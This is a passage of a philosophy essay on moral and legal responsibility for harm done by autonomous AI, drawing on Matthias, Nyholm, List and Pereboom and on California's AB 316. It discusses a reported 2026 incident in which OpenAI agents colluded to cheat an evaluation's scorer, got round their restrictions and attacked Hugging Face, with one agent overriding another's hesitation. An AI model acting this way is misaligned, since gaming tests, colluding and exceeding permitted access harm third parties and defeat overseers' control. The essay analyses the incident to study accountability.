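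A candle illustrates the second step. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias illustrates the third step with an imaginary lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift is not faulty, because learning by trial and error requires making some errors. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

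Matthias sets determinism aside in a footnote because he thinks, rightly, that it makes no difference to this practical problem. Even if the lift were completely deterministic, like the program whose answers Turing challenged people to predict, its manufacturer wouldn't know what it would do next.

The last step of the argument is less convincing, because people can be responsible for harm without having predicted the exact event. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, or when. A company selling a robot that experiments with new ways of running can expect it to hit somebody. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. He also dismisses statistics, arguing that knowing how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors. But the manufacturer doesn't need a guarantee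 to know what risk it is taking with other people, and we usually judge whether someone was careless by the risk they took.

A gap in responsibility remains if a machine does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. This can happen with ordinary machines too. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a long radio delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias worried that such losses would become common as people relied on learning machines for more tasks.

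The Hugging Face incident is not a clear example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would attack that company in that week, but they had been getting round their restrictions since May. Matthias also thought that we could find out what a neural network had learned only by testing its behaviour. But OpenAI's agents wrote out much of their reasoning, and when OpenAI reviewed it afterwards, it found that forbidden communication between agents had increased during training.

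It is harder to say which person at OpenAI was responsible, because the people who saw the signs in May were apparently not the ones who led the response in July. Perhaps no single employee knew enough to be at fault. But List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that companies are morally responsible for what they do. If so, OpenAI could be responsible even if none of its employees was. People who doubt that a company is an agent can still say that its managers should make sure warnings reach the people who need them.

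### Why people might still answer for it

Nyholm's view of human–robot collaboration suggests looking for the people who start, supervise and manage a machine's work. If an adult sends a six-year-old to steal a purse, we blame the adult, even if the child worked out how to do it. OpenAI likewise chose the tests and the safeguards, which were fewer than it uses for models it releases to the public.

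The supervision failed, though, as the agents worked together for days without OpenAI noticing. A defender of Nyholm's view can reply that supervisors are responsible for what they ought to have noticed, just as a lifeguard who falls asleep is still responsible for the swimmers. Matthias would object that nobody can supervise some machines, such as a program that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building, because they work too fast and process too much information at once. But somebody still decided to run the machine without a supervisor, and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable.

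Keshet thinks responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, because a language model doesn't commit itself to anything. This may be a good reason not to blame the model, but it doesn't show that anyone else is to blame. An avalanche doesn't commit itself to anything either, and often nobody is responsible for one. Matthias could agree with everything Keshet says about the model and still believe there is a responsibility gap. To rule that out, Keshet would also have to argue that some person had control or was careless.

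List leaves open the possibility that AI systems will one day be responsible themselves. He thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. In his view, great apes probably have free will without this capacity. A chimpanzee that bites its keeper may have chosen to, but we don't think it has done anything morally wrong.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's agents were in the same position as the chimpanzee. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but noted that the goal was still to find a solution. Another wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. A third agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. We usually blame people more if they knew they were doing wrong. But a model trained on human writing might produce such sentences whether or not it understands them.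 We would have better evidence of moral understanding if agents regularly stopped after raising these objections.

### Correction without blame

Free-will sceptics do not have to decide whether the agents or the engineers deserve blame, because they think nobody does. They would ask how to prevent another attack. Pereboom's comparison with quarantine applies almost literally to AI systems. OpenAI says it quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and tightened its restrictions, and none of these steps required anyone to resent the model.

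The sceptic would treat the engineers in much the same way. The company might change its procedures, train its staff better, or move someone to a different job, but nobody would say that the engineers deserved to suffer. Air-accident investigators already work somewhat like this. They try to find out what caused a crash to prevent another, and they leave blame to others. One advantage is that people are more willing to report their mistakes.

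Many philosophers object to treating people only in this way. P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, argued in 1962 that resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are part of relating to someone as a person. We may sometimes see a person as someone to manage, cure or train, for example if he is seriously ill, but Strawson thought we could not relate to everyone that way. C. S. Lewis had argued in 1949 that if we stop asking what a criminal deserves, we lose the limit on what we may do to him, because a cure goes on until the experts are satisfied. OpenAI can retrain a model until it behaves well, but most people would be horrified if a prison altered a burglar's brain for the same purpose.

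The sceptic can answer Lewis by basing the limits on the burglar's interests. The burglar can suffer and has plans for his life, whether or not he has free will, so the state should do no more to him than public safety requires. This also explains why we may retrain a model more freely than a person, if the model has no feelings. Strawson's objection is harder to answer completely. Sceptics can still reason with the burglar and ask him to apologise, as Pereboom recommends, but they have to give up the idea that he deserves to suffer for what he did, which some people would welcome but his victims may not.

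Sceptics about free will can still support making a company pay for the damage its systems do, because payment compensates the victims and encourages companies to be more careful.

### California's answer

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is about payment of this kind. In a civil lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and according to the law firm Baker Botts it took effect on 1 January 2026.

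The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes one defendant who tried this argument but gives no example of one who won with it. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused to pay and told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02.

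An earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), calls AI systems tools and denies that they are "responsible actors". The law does not depend on this view. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so a judge can accept that a system acted autonomously and still rule that this excuses nobody, without deciding whether the system is an agent or has free will.

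AB 316 closes only part of Matthias's gap. If the executive sued the lift's manufacturer, the company could not argue that the lift had acted by itself. But to win a negligence claim, he would have to show that the company had created an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. TechNet, a technology industry group, had complained that an early version of the bill would prevent companies from arguing about foreseeability, and feared that this would lead to strict liability, in which a defendant has to pay even without being at fault. The Senate amended the bill in September to clarify which defences and evidence it affected (California Legislature, 2025). The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

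So if nobody could have foreseen the harm, the injured person may still lose the case and get nothing. Strict liability, which the law already applies to certain products and to owners of dangerous animals, would close this gap more completely. But it would settle only who pays, and the payer may have done nothing wrong.

In a California lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could not use its agents' autonomy as a defence. The warnings since May would also make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour.

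### The agents' motives and the company's responsibility

OpenAI invited two people from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what its agents had been trying to do. They spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the messages to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

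Others also explained the attack in terms of the agents' aims. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that the models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

These explanations are useful partly because the agents were mistaken. Some had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would reject answers they got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept working on the attack for days. We can explain why they continued by their false belief about the scorer, but not by how it actually worked. By List's standard, this is a good reason to regard them as intentional agents, at least during the test.

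Explaining why an agent did something does not establish who should answer for it, so OpenAI could still be responsible for what the agents did. If a dog digs under a fence because it wants the neighbour's hens, and its owner knew about the hole, the owner should pay for the hens. Greenblatt says the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so its findings about motives do not clear the company. OpenAI described both the agents' aims and its own missed warnings in the same post, without contradiction.

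The two ways of speaking would conflict if the agents' motives took responsibility away from the company. This sometimes happens with people. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, we mostly blame the burglar, because he knew burglary was wrong and chose to do it. If an AI system ever had the moral understanding that List requires, its developer could try to shift the blame in the same way. But we would also blame the builder if he had seen someone trying to open the house's windows the week before and left the ladder there anyway.
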